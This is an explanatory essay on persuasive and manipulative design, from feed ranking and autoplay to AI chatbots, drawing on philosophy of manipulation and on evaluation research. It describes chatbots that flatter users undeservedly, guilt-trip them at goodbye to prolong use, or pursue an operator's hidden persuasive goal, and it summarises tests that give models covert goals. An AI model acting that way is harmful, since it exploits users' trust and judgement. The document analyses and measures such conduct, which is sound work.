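# Persuasive and Manipulative Design, from Social Media Feeds to AI Chatbots

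## Persuasive technology, engagement and chatbots: the background

Persuasive design means shaping a product to influence what its users believe or do. Examples include a fitness watch that congratulates its wearer and a shopping site with a countdown clock beside the price. Manipulative design is persuasive design that works by impairing or exploiting people's judgement, though philosophers, designers and lawyers disagree about where it begins. Salesmen practised both long before computers, but companies can now watch how millions of people respond to a design and change it the same week.

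Two kinds of product have drawn most of the concern. A social media feed, such as those on Facebook or TikTok, selects and orders other people's posts. An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, writes its own replies to what one person has just typed. Research on chatbots is much newer than research on feeds, and much of its vocabulary comes from work that began before either product existed.

### From scarce attention to dark patterns

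The starting premise, that information uses up attention, comes from a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon, which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, and he remarked that a world rich in rabbits is a world poor in lettuce. Similarly, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden therefore falls on the people who receive information, because they have to spend time on it. Simon was fairly relaxed about this because he thought common sense protected people from the worst of it. He passed on his father's rule never to sign anything in front of a salesman, since a day's delay gives the listener time to find the hole in the argument, provided the salesman leaves.

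Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, proposed a new field called "captology" (from "computers as persuasive technologies") and defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that changes a person's attitudes or behaviours. Under his definition, persuasion requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Since machines have no intentions of their own, Fogg counted a computer as persuasive only if a person meant it to persuade. That person could be the maker, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter to change his own behaviour.

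Fogg also distinguished three ways a computer can persuade. As a tool, it makes an action easier or supplies information. As a medium, it provides an experience, such as a simulation of where a risky choice might lead. As a social actor, it draws on the habits people have with one another, such as taking turns, returning a greeting or enjoying praise. His example of a social actor was a CD-ROM for children in which a cartoon character urged them to eat fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did. In the introduction to his later book, *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg listed human roles that computers were starting to take over, including teacher, therapist, clergyman and salesperson, any of which a modern chatbot can play.

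In 2009 Fogg added a model of behaviour that product designers still use. His website, *Fogg Behavior Model*, summarises it as B=MAP, meaning that a behaviour happens when motivation, ability and a prompt are present at the same moment. If someone fails to act, at least one of the three was missing. A designer might apply the model to a phone notification, where the buzz is the prompt, opening the app with one tap requires almost no ability, and curiosity about who has written supplies the motivation. Fogg first called the prompt a "trigger" but, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model*, changed the word in 2019 because it had picked up bad connotations. The model is more useful as a checklist than as a testable theory, since an observer can explain any failure to act afterwards by naming whichever element seems to have been absent.

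Behavioural economists were meanwhile studying how much the layout of a choice affects what people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named the policy version of this work in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge, in their sense, predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing what the options cost, and it is easy to avoid. An example is putting fruit at eye level instead of banning junk food. Defaults, the options that take effect when a person does nothing, are the best-known kind. Countries that presume consent to organ donation have much higher consent rates than countries that ask people to sign up.

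Thaler and Sunstein had benevolent institutions in mind. In *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future*, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) argue that neither supporters nor critics of nudging foresaw how eagerly businesses would use the same techniques against their customers. Thaler and Sunstein now call the bad version of nudging "sludge". UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that sells a subscription in one click but makes readers call during limited hours to cancel.

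The term "dark patterns" comes from Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science. In *Dark Patterns*, a July 2010 blog post, Brignull (2010) observed that designers called bad design caused by laziness or error "antipatterns", but had no word for design carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done. His first examples included airlines that slip insurance into the basket and mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. He left out plain scams because he was interested in the methods of respectable companies. According to *Dr Harry Brignull*, his profile on Deceptive Patterns, the website he founded in 2010, his vocabulary has since been adopted in law and regulation.

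### Why engagement is worth money, and how an A/B test picks a design

Engagement is the measured use of a service, such as clicks, minutes, messages and return visits. For a service funded by advertising, revenue is roughly the number of users, times the hours each one spends, times the advertisements shown per hour, times the price of an advertisement. While a service is young, the number of users is the easiest of these to raise. Hotmail, a free email service that opened in 1996, did it by adding an advertisement for itself to the foot of every message its users sent. Eventually new users become scarce and, as Narayanan and colleagues recount, the teams that worked on growth turn their techniques on existing users. Those techniques extract money, data and attention. Attention supports the other two, since people who stay longer buy more, reveal more about themselves and see more advertisements.

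Subscriptions tie revenue to use less directly. A subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing extra for another hour, and with a chatbot that hour adds to the company's computing costs. But people who open a product every day are less likely to cancel than people who have forgotten about it, and free users who keep reaching the free version's limits have a reason to pay. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion in December 2026, of whom roughly one in twelve pays, which leaves many free users to convert.

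Companies run A/B tests to find out which design produces more engagement. Suppose a video service wants fewer people to leave at the end of a free trial. It randomly splits 2,000 customers who have clicked "cancel" into two equal groups, and shows one the current cancellation page (version A) and the other a new page (version B). In the first group, 100 customers change their minds and stay, compared with 150 in the second. Because the split was random, the two groups should be alike apart from chance differences, so the company can attribute the increase to the new page. It then adopts version B and tests further changes against it.

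Large services run dozens of these tests at once. Douglas Bowman, once a leading visual designer at Google, complained in 2009 that a team there was testing 41 shades of blue because it could not decide between two. Testing matters to dark patterns because designers can learn only general principles from psychology, such as the principle that urgency makes people buy. A shop needs a test to find out whether its fake countdown should start at five minutes or at fifteen, and the test takes only a few lines of code.

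A test can also lead to a manipulative design that nobody intended. Narayanan and colleagues describe a search engine that tests a smaller "Sponsored" label on its advertisements. Clicks rise at once, partly because some people no longer notice that they are clicking on an advertisement, so the smaller label wins. Those people may come to trust the search engine less over the following year, but the test ends too early to detect this. Narayanan and colleagues suggest also tracking at least one long-term measure, such as how many users the service retains. Tracking retention would help with the label but would do little about the cancellation page, since making it difficult to leave also improves retention.

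### What a feed and a chatbot do to produce what the user sees

A recommender system is the algorithm that chooses and orders the items in a feed. It usually works in stages. A quick filter first cuts the millions of available posts and videos down to some hundreds that might suit the user. A second model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways, such as clicking, watching to the end or commenting. The company has given each reaction a weight. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results for each item and puts the items with the highest totals at the top.

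If a click counts for 1 point and a comment for 10, a post with a 50% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.6. A post with a 20% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a comment scores 0.7 and ranks above it. The company therefore decides what the feed is for when it sets the weights, even though nobody there looks at the individual post. The probabilities come from records of what this user and similar users did before, and each new reaction is added to those records.

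A chatbot generates new text instead of selecting from existing posts. It runs on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every "token", which may be a piece of a word). The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Engineers train the model by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of writing and adjusting billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors.

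After that stage, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, a form of fine-tuning. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring method rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. In training on feedback, the scores come from people's judgements, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, or from a second model trained to predict those judgements. The chatbot therefore produces more of what people approve of, which is not always accurate or good for them.

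The system prompt and memory also shape a chatbot's replies after training. The system prompt is the written instructions that the company puts in front of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The same model can act as a patient tutor under one system prompt and a flirtatious companion under another. Memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations. Usually, the software adds the relevant notes, such as the user's job or a recent divorce, to the text the model reads before it replies, so the chatbot can tailor its words to one person without any new training.

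A chatbot's words depend on its training data, fine-tuning, system prompt and safety measures, and on the user's own messages, so a manipulative sentence may have several origins. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington, contrasts this with older interfaces, where a dark pattern is usually a visible layout choice, such as the placement of a button. Chatbot output is also harder to document. An investigator can photograph a hidden cancel button, but a chatbot's words can differ from one session to the next, so a message urging the user to stay a little longer may not appear again when she looks for it.

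Fogg made intent central to persuasion, but Joshi and colleagues judge dark patterns from the user's side, whether or not a designer intended them. They still assign companies some responsibility, because developers can tune a model to favour engagement, and some chatbots show patterns that others lack, which suggests that design choices play a part. Their report sorts 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots, drawn mostly from earlier research on other technologies. It includes some documented cases but does not measure how common the patterns are or how well they work.

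### How many people use chatbots, and for what

About half to two thirds of American adults use chatbots, depending on the survey, and the share is growing rapidly. *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center put the figure at 49% in June, up from 33% two years earlier. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University poll from May, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week, compared with 52% in early 2025. The surveys may differ because of their wording, since some people use a language model inside another product and would not say that they use a chatbot.

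Use of chatbots for company and comfort is harder to measure because estimates depend on what counts as such use. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) estimates that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social dealings with AI. Yam (2026), in the Pew survey *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans say chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social and mental health support, though views differ by age and race. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, also for Pew, found that young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

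Politics is a much smaller use of chatbots. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of American adults were using them to get election information shortly before the November elections. A chatbot that discusses candidates only when asked might therefore reach few voters, even if it is very persuasive.

In the May poll by Rainie and Anderson, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated by a language model, and 39% said they were growing too dependent on it for answers. These figures reflect what users felt, so they leave out anyone a chatbot influenced without their noticing and may include people who merely disliked an answer. Measuring influence requires an experiment that compares people who used the chatbot or feed with similar people who did not.

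### Reading the results of experiments

Researchers report the results of such experiments in a few standard units, which the test of the two cancellation pages can illustrate. The share of customers who stayed rose from 10% to 15%. That is a rise of 5 percentage points, the difference between the two shares, or 50% relative to the original 10%. The company would probably prefer to publicize the 50% because it sounds larger. With 1,000 people on each page, chance could account for some of the difference, so researchers usually give a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 2 to 8 percentage points.

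An odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. On the new page they are 150/850, or 0.176, and on the old one 100/900, or 0.111. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.6, where 1 would mean no difference. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two shares (1.5 here). When it is common, the odds ratio is much larger. For example, a rise from 50% to 75% has an odds ratio of 3, although the ratio of the shares is only 1.5.

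Attitudes are usually measured as scores, and researchers express differences between them in standard deviations. Suppose the video service also asks both groups how much they trust it, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 54 with the old page and 50 with the new one. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how much people's scores vary, which the standard deviation measures. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the new page has lowered trust by 4/20, or 0.2 standard deviations. About 58% of customers who saw the old page would then trust the service more than the average customer who saw the new one.

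Psychologists commonly call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels don't reflect how many people an influence reaches. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people, but an experimental effect only scales up this way if it also occurs in ordinary use, where people aren't paid to read to the end.

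## What makes influence manipulative

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's minds without showing that it manipulated them, because a good argument changes minds too. To tell manipulation from good argument, researchers need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen. Autoplay, for example, is manipulative under some of these definitions but not others.

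### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

*Power and dignity* (Zardiashvili, 2024), a doctoral thesis on online advertising, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a teacher who wants students to attend class in person during the Covid-19 pandemic. A teacher who explains that discussion flows better in the room is using rational persuasion, since the students can weigh the reasons and stay at home if they find them weak. Offering chocolate cake after class is persuasion by incentive, which makes one option more attractive and leaves the other open. If the university starts marking everyone who attends online as absent, it coerces the students, because staying at home is no longer an acceptable choice. If the teacher falsely claims that the university has this rule, the students have the same options as before but misunderstand them. This is deception,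 or causing false beliefs, which Zardiashvili treats as a type of manipulation.

True statements can also manipulate people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes.

Psychologists use "persuasion" for any attempt to change minds, while philosophers usually reserve it for giving reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the broad sense and treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. Many philosophers treat the two as opposites.

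Some influence that lies between rational persuasion and coercion is not manipulative. In *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, the philosopher Michael Klenk gives the example of an applicant who dresses smartly for a job interview. Wearing a suit neither gives the interviewer an argument nor forces them to do anything, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

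Nudges, the gentle forms of steering that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, also belong in this middle ground. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when the surgeon says that 90% survive it than when she says that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that she has to put it one way or the other. Robert Noggle responds with an analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Passengers in a crowded subway carriage cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. By the same reasoning, having to put some post at the top of a feed does not make every way of choosing it acceptable.

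### Six accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit a vulnerability, such as a bias, a gap in knowledge or a low mood, and manipulation is more worrying when it targets one person's particular weaknesses. Only the hiding is essential, though. Suppose a woman who loves martinis but worries about her weight plans to spend the evening drinking. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober. The articles are accurate, and she would agree that she made the better choice. According to Susser and colleagues, her friends still manipulated her, because she thought the decision was her own and didn't know they had arranged it. If they had openly put martinis in front of her to get her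 to drink, that would have been temptation rather than manipulation, because she could have taken their influence into account.

Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. In a 1996 paper he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. On his account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and makes him unjustly suspicious. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether the state of mind must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator need only think it is.

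Nagging is a harder problem for Noggle, since a teenager can wear a parent down into buying a new phone without making her believe or feel anything inappropriate. His 2025 "Mistake Account" therefore adds another kind of mistake, akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The parent buys the phone even though she still thinks it is a bad idea. Whether all manipulative pressure works through akrasia is still disputed.

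Other writers say that manipulation bypasses reason, but they often leave unclear how completely it must do so. If it has to produce behaviour without any deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and peer pressure don't count as manipulation. If any non-rational influence is enough, then wearing a suit to an interview counts, and so do graphic warnings about smoking. Massimo Renzo's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, avoids both problems. On his view, the manipulator needs the victim to keep reasoning, but intentionally interferes so that the victim responds badly to the reasons she has.

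In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She takes it to stay on good terms with him, without being convinced that she needs it. Manipulation here is a form of pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but falls short of coercion. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one way of manipulating people, so they can accept that some manipulation involves no pressure.

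Cass Sunstein, the co-author of *Nudge*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection (quoted in Susser and colleagues). He rejects hiddenness as the test because it is unclear what must be hidden. For example, a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets does not explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that the warnings are not a hidden influence, because smokers can guess roughly why they are there. The influence would be hidden, they argue, if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to frighten people away from smoking and towards drinking.

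They also object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper may be justified. But if it is justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so Sunstein's definition would not count it as manipulation.

Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that influence is manipulative when it aims at some result but the method is not chosen to show people their reasons. He uses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. Klenk considers this manipulation. His test also covers YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, because the system selects videos for their effect on viewing, whether or not they give the viewer any reason to watch.

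### Five cases

Applying the six accounts to the same five cases shows where they disagree. A state registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. A video service starts the next episode a few seconds after the last one ends. A companion chatbot, sold as a friend or partner, tells a user who says goodnight that it will be lonely without her. A user asks a general-purpose chatbot to correct the spelling in her ordinary poem, and it does so but adds that the poem is brilliant. Another chatbot gives a user a long list of true and relevant facts in favour of a policy, without mentioning that its operator instructed it to persuade her.

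None of the philosophers ruled on all five, so most of these verdicts are applications of their definitions.

| Is it manipulative? | Organ-donor default | Autoplay | Guilt-laden goodbye | Unasked-for flattery | Facts with an undisclosed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, if the state explains it openly | No, since viewers can see what it does | Only if she wrongly believes that the chatbot will suffer | Yes, if someone meant it to work unnoticed | Yes |
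| Faulty mental states (Noggle) | Usually not | If she watches against her better judgement | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Partly: she may misjudge the source but not the policy |
| Bypassed reason | Yes, for people who never consider the question | Partly, since it starts before she decides | Only on a loose reading | Only on a loose reading | No |
| Pressure | No | Slightly | Yes | No | No |
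| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Depends on how much is enough | Depends on how much is enough | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if officials chose it only because it works | Yes | Yes, if it is there because it keeps users talking | Yes, if it is there because users like it | Yes, if the facts were picked only for their effect |

The accounts reach different verdicts because they examine different things. Susser and colleagues ask what the user knows about the influence, Noggle asks what state of mind it is meant to produce in her, and Klenk asks how a person or system chose the method. In the fact-filled argument, everything the user reads is sound, so any fault lies in the undisclosed goal or in how the operator's system picked the facts. Disclosing the goal would satisfy Susser and colleagues but not Klenk, who counts Gorin's politician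 as a manipulator even though she campaigns openly.

Susser and colleagues considered a practice that closely resembles autoplay. The ride-hailing company Uber sends drivers their next ride request before the current trip ends. Susser and colleagues compared this to the queues on Netflix. The practice exploits the fact that people need time to make decisions. But drivers fully understand what is happening, so it is "not an obviously manipulative" practice, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

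The chatbot's goodbye differs from an ordinary guilt trip because it may be false. A father who says that he will worry is probably telling the truth. If a user falsely believes that the chatbot will be lonely, Susser and colleagues can call the message manipulative because of that false belief. Their definition still doesn't cover the case where she sees through the message but stays anyway because leaving feels vaguely rude.

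Klenk's view applies to all five cases, including a donor default that may save lives. He accepts that it needs limits, or nearly every generative AI system will qualify as manipulative. Some philosophers conclude from disagreements like these that no definition will fit. Anne Barnhill recommends identifying the specific feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. This is often more useful for judging a product than deciding whether to call it manipulative, because a designer can act on "the praise is false" more easily than on "the chatbot is manipulative".

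### Listing features instead

Researchers who study products have tended to follow this course. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?*, concluded that what people call dark patterns are related but distinct, like members of a family. They list six attributes. Four concern the choices themselves:

- **Asymmetric:** one choice is more work than another, such as accepting in one click and declining in six.
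- **Restrictive:** an option that users ought to have is missing.
- **Disparate treatment:** one group does worse than another, as when a game lets players who can afford it pay to skip ahead.
- **Covert:** users cannot see how the design steers them.

The remaining two concern information. A deceptive design creates false beliefs through misstatements or omissions. An information-hiding design obscures or delays information users need, such as a fee that appears only on the last page.

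Autoplay is asymmetric because continuing takes no effort and stopping takes some, but the organ-donor default is asymmetric for the same reason. An attribute therefore describes how a design pushes people, not whether the push is wrong, which Mathur and colleagues treat as a separate question. The six attributes also fit chatbots unevenly. Undeserved flattery is deceptive, but the guilt-inducing goodbye fits none of the six well unless the chatbot's claim of loneliness is false.

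Carroll and colleagues designed their scheme for AI systems, including recommender systems and language models. They describe manipulation along four axes, none of which is easy to measure.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people when doing so raises its reward in training. A recommender rewarded for engagement may do well by drawing users into a long video series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue. Engineers can sometimes trace such incentives with diagrams of cause and effect. But a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it.

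A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require the system to have a mind, and is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this is unreliable, partly because they tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Researchers can instead test how well users understand the system, although even its developers may understand it poorly.

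*Harm* means that the person would have been better off without the system's action, so measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without that action. For a feed, the alternative could be posts in chronological order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Some researchers avoid this estimate by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster.

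When a chatbot flatters a poet, the incentive is clear if the developer trained it on users' approval. The flattery is highly covert if she takes it for an honest opinion, and it may do no harm unless she gives up her job to write. Intent is much harder to establish than incentive, covertness or harm.

### When nobody intends it

For Susser and colleagues, influence is manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden. They argue that people expect some causes of their behaviour to escape their notice, but don't expect others to interfere in secret. This requirement covers con artists but can miss manipulation that arises from automated testing. Klenk's blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (Cardiff University, 2024) describes A/B testing software that installs the winning version of a page without human approval. A designer who only wanted a "good" page may end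 up with one that exploits its visitors. The same could happen with a chatbot if training on approval inadvertently rewarded flattery.

The visitors fare just as they would have if a person had designed the page to exploit them, which is a problem for the view that manipulation requires intent. But dropping the requirement altogether seems to make the definition too broad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trying out actions during training might once, by accident, do something covert and harmful that also earned a reward. Without the requirement, that single accident would count as manipulation.

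Several philosophers have looked for a standard between deliberate intent and effect alone. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate without meaning to mislead, provided they aim to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how. Applied to companies, this would make a design manipulative if its makers took too little care to rule out manipulative methods. Klenk replaces intent with function. A hard-to-use cancellation page has the function of locking customers in, which explains why it exists even if no employee wanted it to be hard to use. California's privacy law defines dark patterns by their effect, regardless of the company's intent.

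Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for intent in the system's behaviour. If the system adapts to changed conditions in ways that preserve its influence over people, its behaviour looks more like planning than chance. For example, if engineers penalised a chatbot for goodbyes that make users feel guilty and, after more training, it ended conversations with cliffhangers instead, that would be some evidence of intent in their sense. There is no agreed threshold for how much is enough.

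Of these answers, recklessness seems to fit A/B tests and feedback training best. A company may not foresee what its software will select, but it can inspect the result, and if it keeps a profitable design without asking why it works, people have decided to do so. The answer based on function has an advantage when responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody clearly made that decision.

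### When the target can see it

Other objections challenge the idea that manipulation must be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses a case from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. In another case, from Gorin, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. Both women know what is going on, yet most people would say they were manipulated.

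Susser and colleagues deny this. They argue that influence is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and that if she can resist but doesn't, she has acted for bad reasons but the decision is still her own.

Klenk recognises why this position is attractive. Coercion takes away a person's choice, and manipulation also seems to involve some control over her. When the influence is open, it is hard to say what distinguishes manipulation from coercion or from willing agreement. Requiring manipulation to be hidden clearly separates it from both. Klenk thinks indifference to reasons can also separate them, without excluding Janice's father by definition.

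A compromise view requires only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden. This covers Iago, whose victim takes him for a friend, but not a teenager nagging for a phone, who hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

The reply from Susser and colleagues seems to oversimplify Janice's case. Her father did not force her to stay at home, but saying only that bad reasons moved her omits that he kept supplying those reasons all weekend because he knew they would work. Evidence from dark patterns also suggests that awareness protects people less than the hidden-influence account might suggest. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues (2021), quoted in slides published by the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, found that users were generally aware of the influence of manipulative designs but that this awareness did not equip them to oppose it.

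Susser and colleagues could accept that finding and still call those designs coercive or objectionable on other grounds, rather than manipulative, but the finding does affect the remedy. A notice explaining the design should be enough if the only problem is that the influence is hidden, yet a viewer who has read a notice about autoplay still has to act to stop the next video.

### Process harm and outcome harm

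Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from influencing a person in a way that undermines her ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which comes from what she then believes or does. On their definition, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for her. The friends who posted the articles about calories did the drinker process harm but probably no outcome harm.

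Whether manipulation always involves process harm depends on why it is wrong when it leaves someone better off. In a related article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is the challenge to that person's autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so a claim that some technology reduces autonomy needs empirical support. Renzo gives another reason manipulation is wrong, that manipulators use a person's own reasoning as a tool for their ends.

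Tests can measure process harm and outcome harm separately. As a proxy for process harm, they use propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. As a proxy for outcome harm, they use efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. A companion chatbot that sends a guilt-tripping message at every goodbye has high propensity but low efficacy if all its users log off anyway. Propensity is low and efficacy is high if the chatbot rarely sends such messages but keeps a few lonely users up all night.

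Researchers can measure a model's propensity to manipulate from its output alone. Akbulut and colleagues count the manipulative cues in a model's responses. In one condition, they tell the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they give it a covert goal, tell it not to deceive or invent anything, and see which tactics it uses anyway. Measuring efficacy requires human participants, because a simulated user's change of mind is only as informative as the simulation is accurate.

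Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, so they recommend measuring both. Counting cues before release is therefore not a reliable substitute for experiments on people. Testing only for outcomes, which they see as the emphasis of the EU's AI Act, would miss attempts that happened to fail in the laboratory.

Both measures have limits. Researchers cannot ethically cause participants serious harm, so they measure small changes of belief and low-stakes choices instead. A change of belief also doesn't show how it came about, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. The fact-filled argument with an undisclosed goal could score low on manipulative cues and high on belief change. A tester who got that result would still have to side with Susser or Sunstein to decide whether the model had manipulated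 anyone.

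## Interface features that prolong use

Attention capture means keeping people on a service longer, or bringing them back more often, than they would choose on reflection. Much of it depends on small interface features that work in much the same way whatever content the service shows. *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis, 2023) sorts such features, gathered from 43 research papers, into eleven patterns. Four of the patterns deceive people, for example by disguising advertisements as friends' posts or hiding the phone's clock. The other seven, which include infinite scroll and autoplay, are "seductive": they tempt people with a small immediate satisfaction, and most users recognize what is happening.

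The typology defines an attention-capture pattern as a design that exploits known psychological biases or automates steps users would otherwise take themselves, causing them to forget why they came, lose their sense of time and control, and later regret the time they spent. These effects depend on the person as well as the design. In a YouTube study that Monge Roffarello and colleagues cite, participants said recommendations reduced their sense of control in 77% of cases and supported it in 23%, depending on whether they had come for something in particular or only to pass the time.

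### Why people scroll tonight and regret it tomorrow

Economists explain this kind of regret by present bias, the tendency to give immediate effects extra weight over later ones. Suppose half an hour of scrolling in bed brings a user 10 units of pleasure now and 12 units of discomfort tomorrow, when she is tired. If she weighted the two equally, she would put the phone down. But if she gives later effects a weight of only 0.7, tomorrow's discomfort counts as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, which is less than 10, so she scrolls.

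The day before, she would have declined. Both the pleasure and the downside would have been in the future, so she would have compared 0.7 × 10 = 7 with 8.4. Her tastes are the same, but the pleasure is now in the present, where it counts in full.

The same numbers show why small obstacles matter. If continuing takes effort worth 2 units, the immediate benefit falls to 8, which is less than 8.4, and she stops. If a designer removes that effort, she continues. The same effort would not stop someone who expected 20 units of pleasure, so an obstacle this small mainly stops people who were already close to stopping.

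### Stopping points, cues, rewards and losses

Infinite scroll loads more posts before a user reaches the bottom of the page, so she never has to decide whether to load more. Someone who opens Instagram just to see her friends' posts can keep scrolling after she has seen them. Participants in the studies that Monge Roffarello and colleagues reviewed described scrolling without any purpose, and some continued into posts they had already seen, hoping to find something new. One group of researchers named the unpleasant moment when users notice how long they have been scrolling "the 30-Minute Ick Factor". These accounts are good evidence of regret, but they can't show how much time infinite scroll adds.

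Netflix's autoplay gives viewers five seconds to stop the next episode before it starts. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers randomly assigned half of 76 regular Netflix users in the United States to turn autoplay off. After 10 to 17 days, they compared everyone's viewing records with the previous six months. Relative to the group that kept autoplay, the group without it watched 21 fewer minutes a day, in sessions that were almost 18 minutes shorter, and its gaps between episodes grew by about 24 seconds. The researchers detected no change in the time between sessions, so they found no sign that people came back sooner to catch up.

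The 21-minute difference is large for people who usually watched about 50 minutes a day, but it probably overstates autoplay's effect. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix. Viewing rose less in the group without autoplay, so the 21 minutes is a difference between the groups, not a cut from people's normal viewing. The records also cover everything Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and autoplay can keep episodes playing after they do, so some of the difference may be playback that nobody watched.

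Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. About a third planned to leave it off. One of them had found that reaching for the remote three times made it obvious that they were on their third episode.

Notifications start new sessions by prompting people to open the app while they are doing something else. A person allows them so that she will hear when a friend writes, but the service can then use the same channel for what Monge Roffarello and colleagues call recapture notifications, such as news of a post by someone she has never followed. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports that one notification disrupts concentration for about seven seconds. How often people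 check their phones and how many notifications they receive predict this distraction better than their total screen time.

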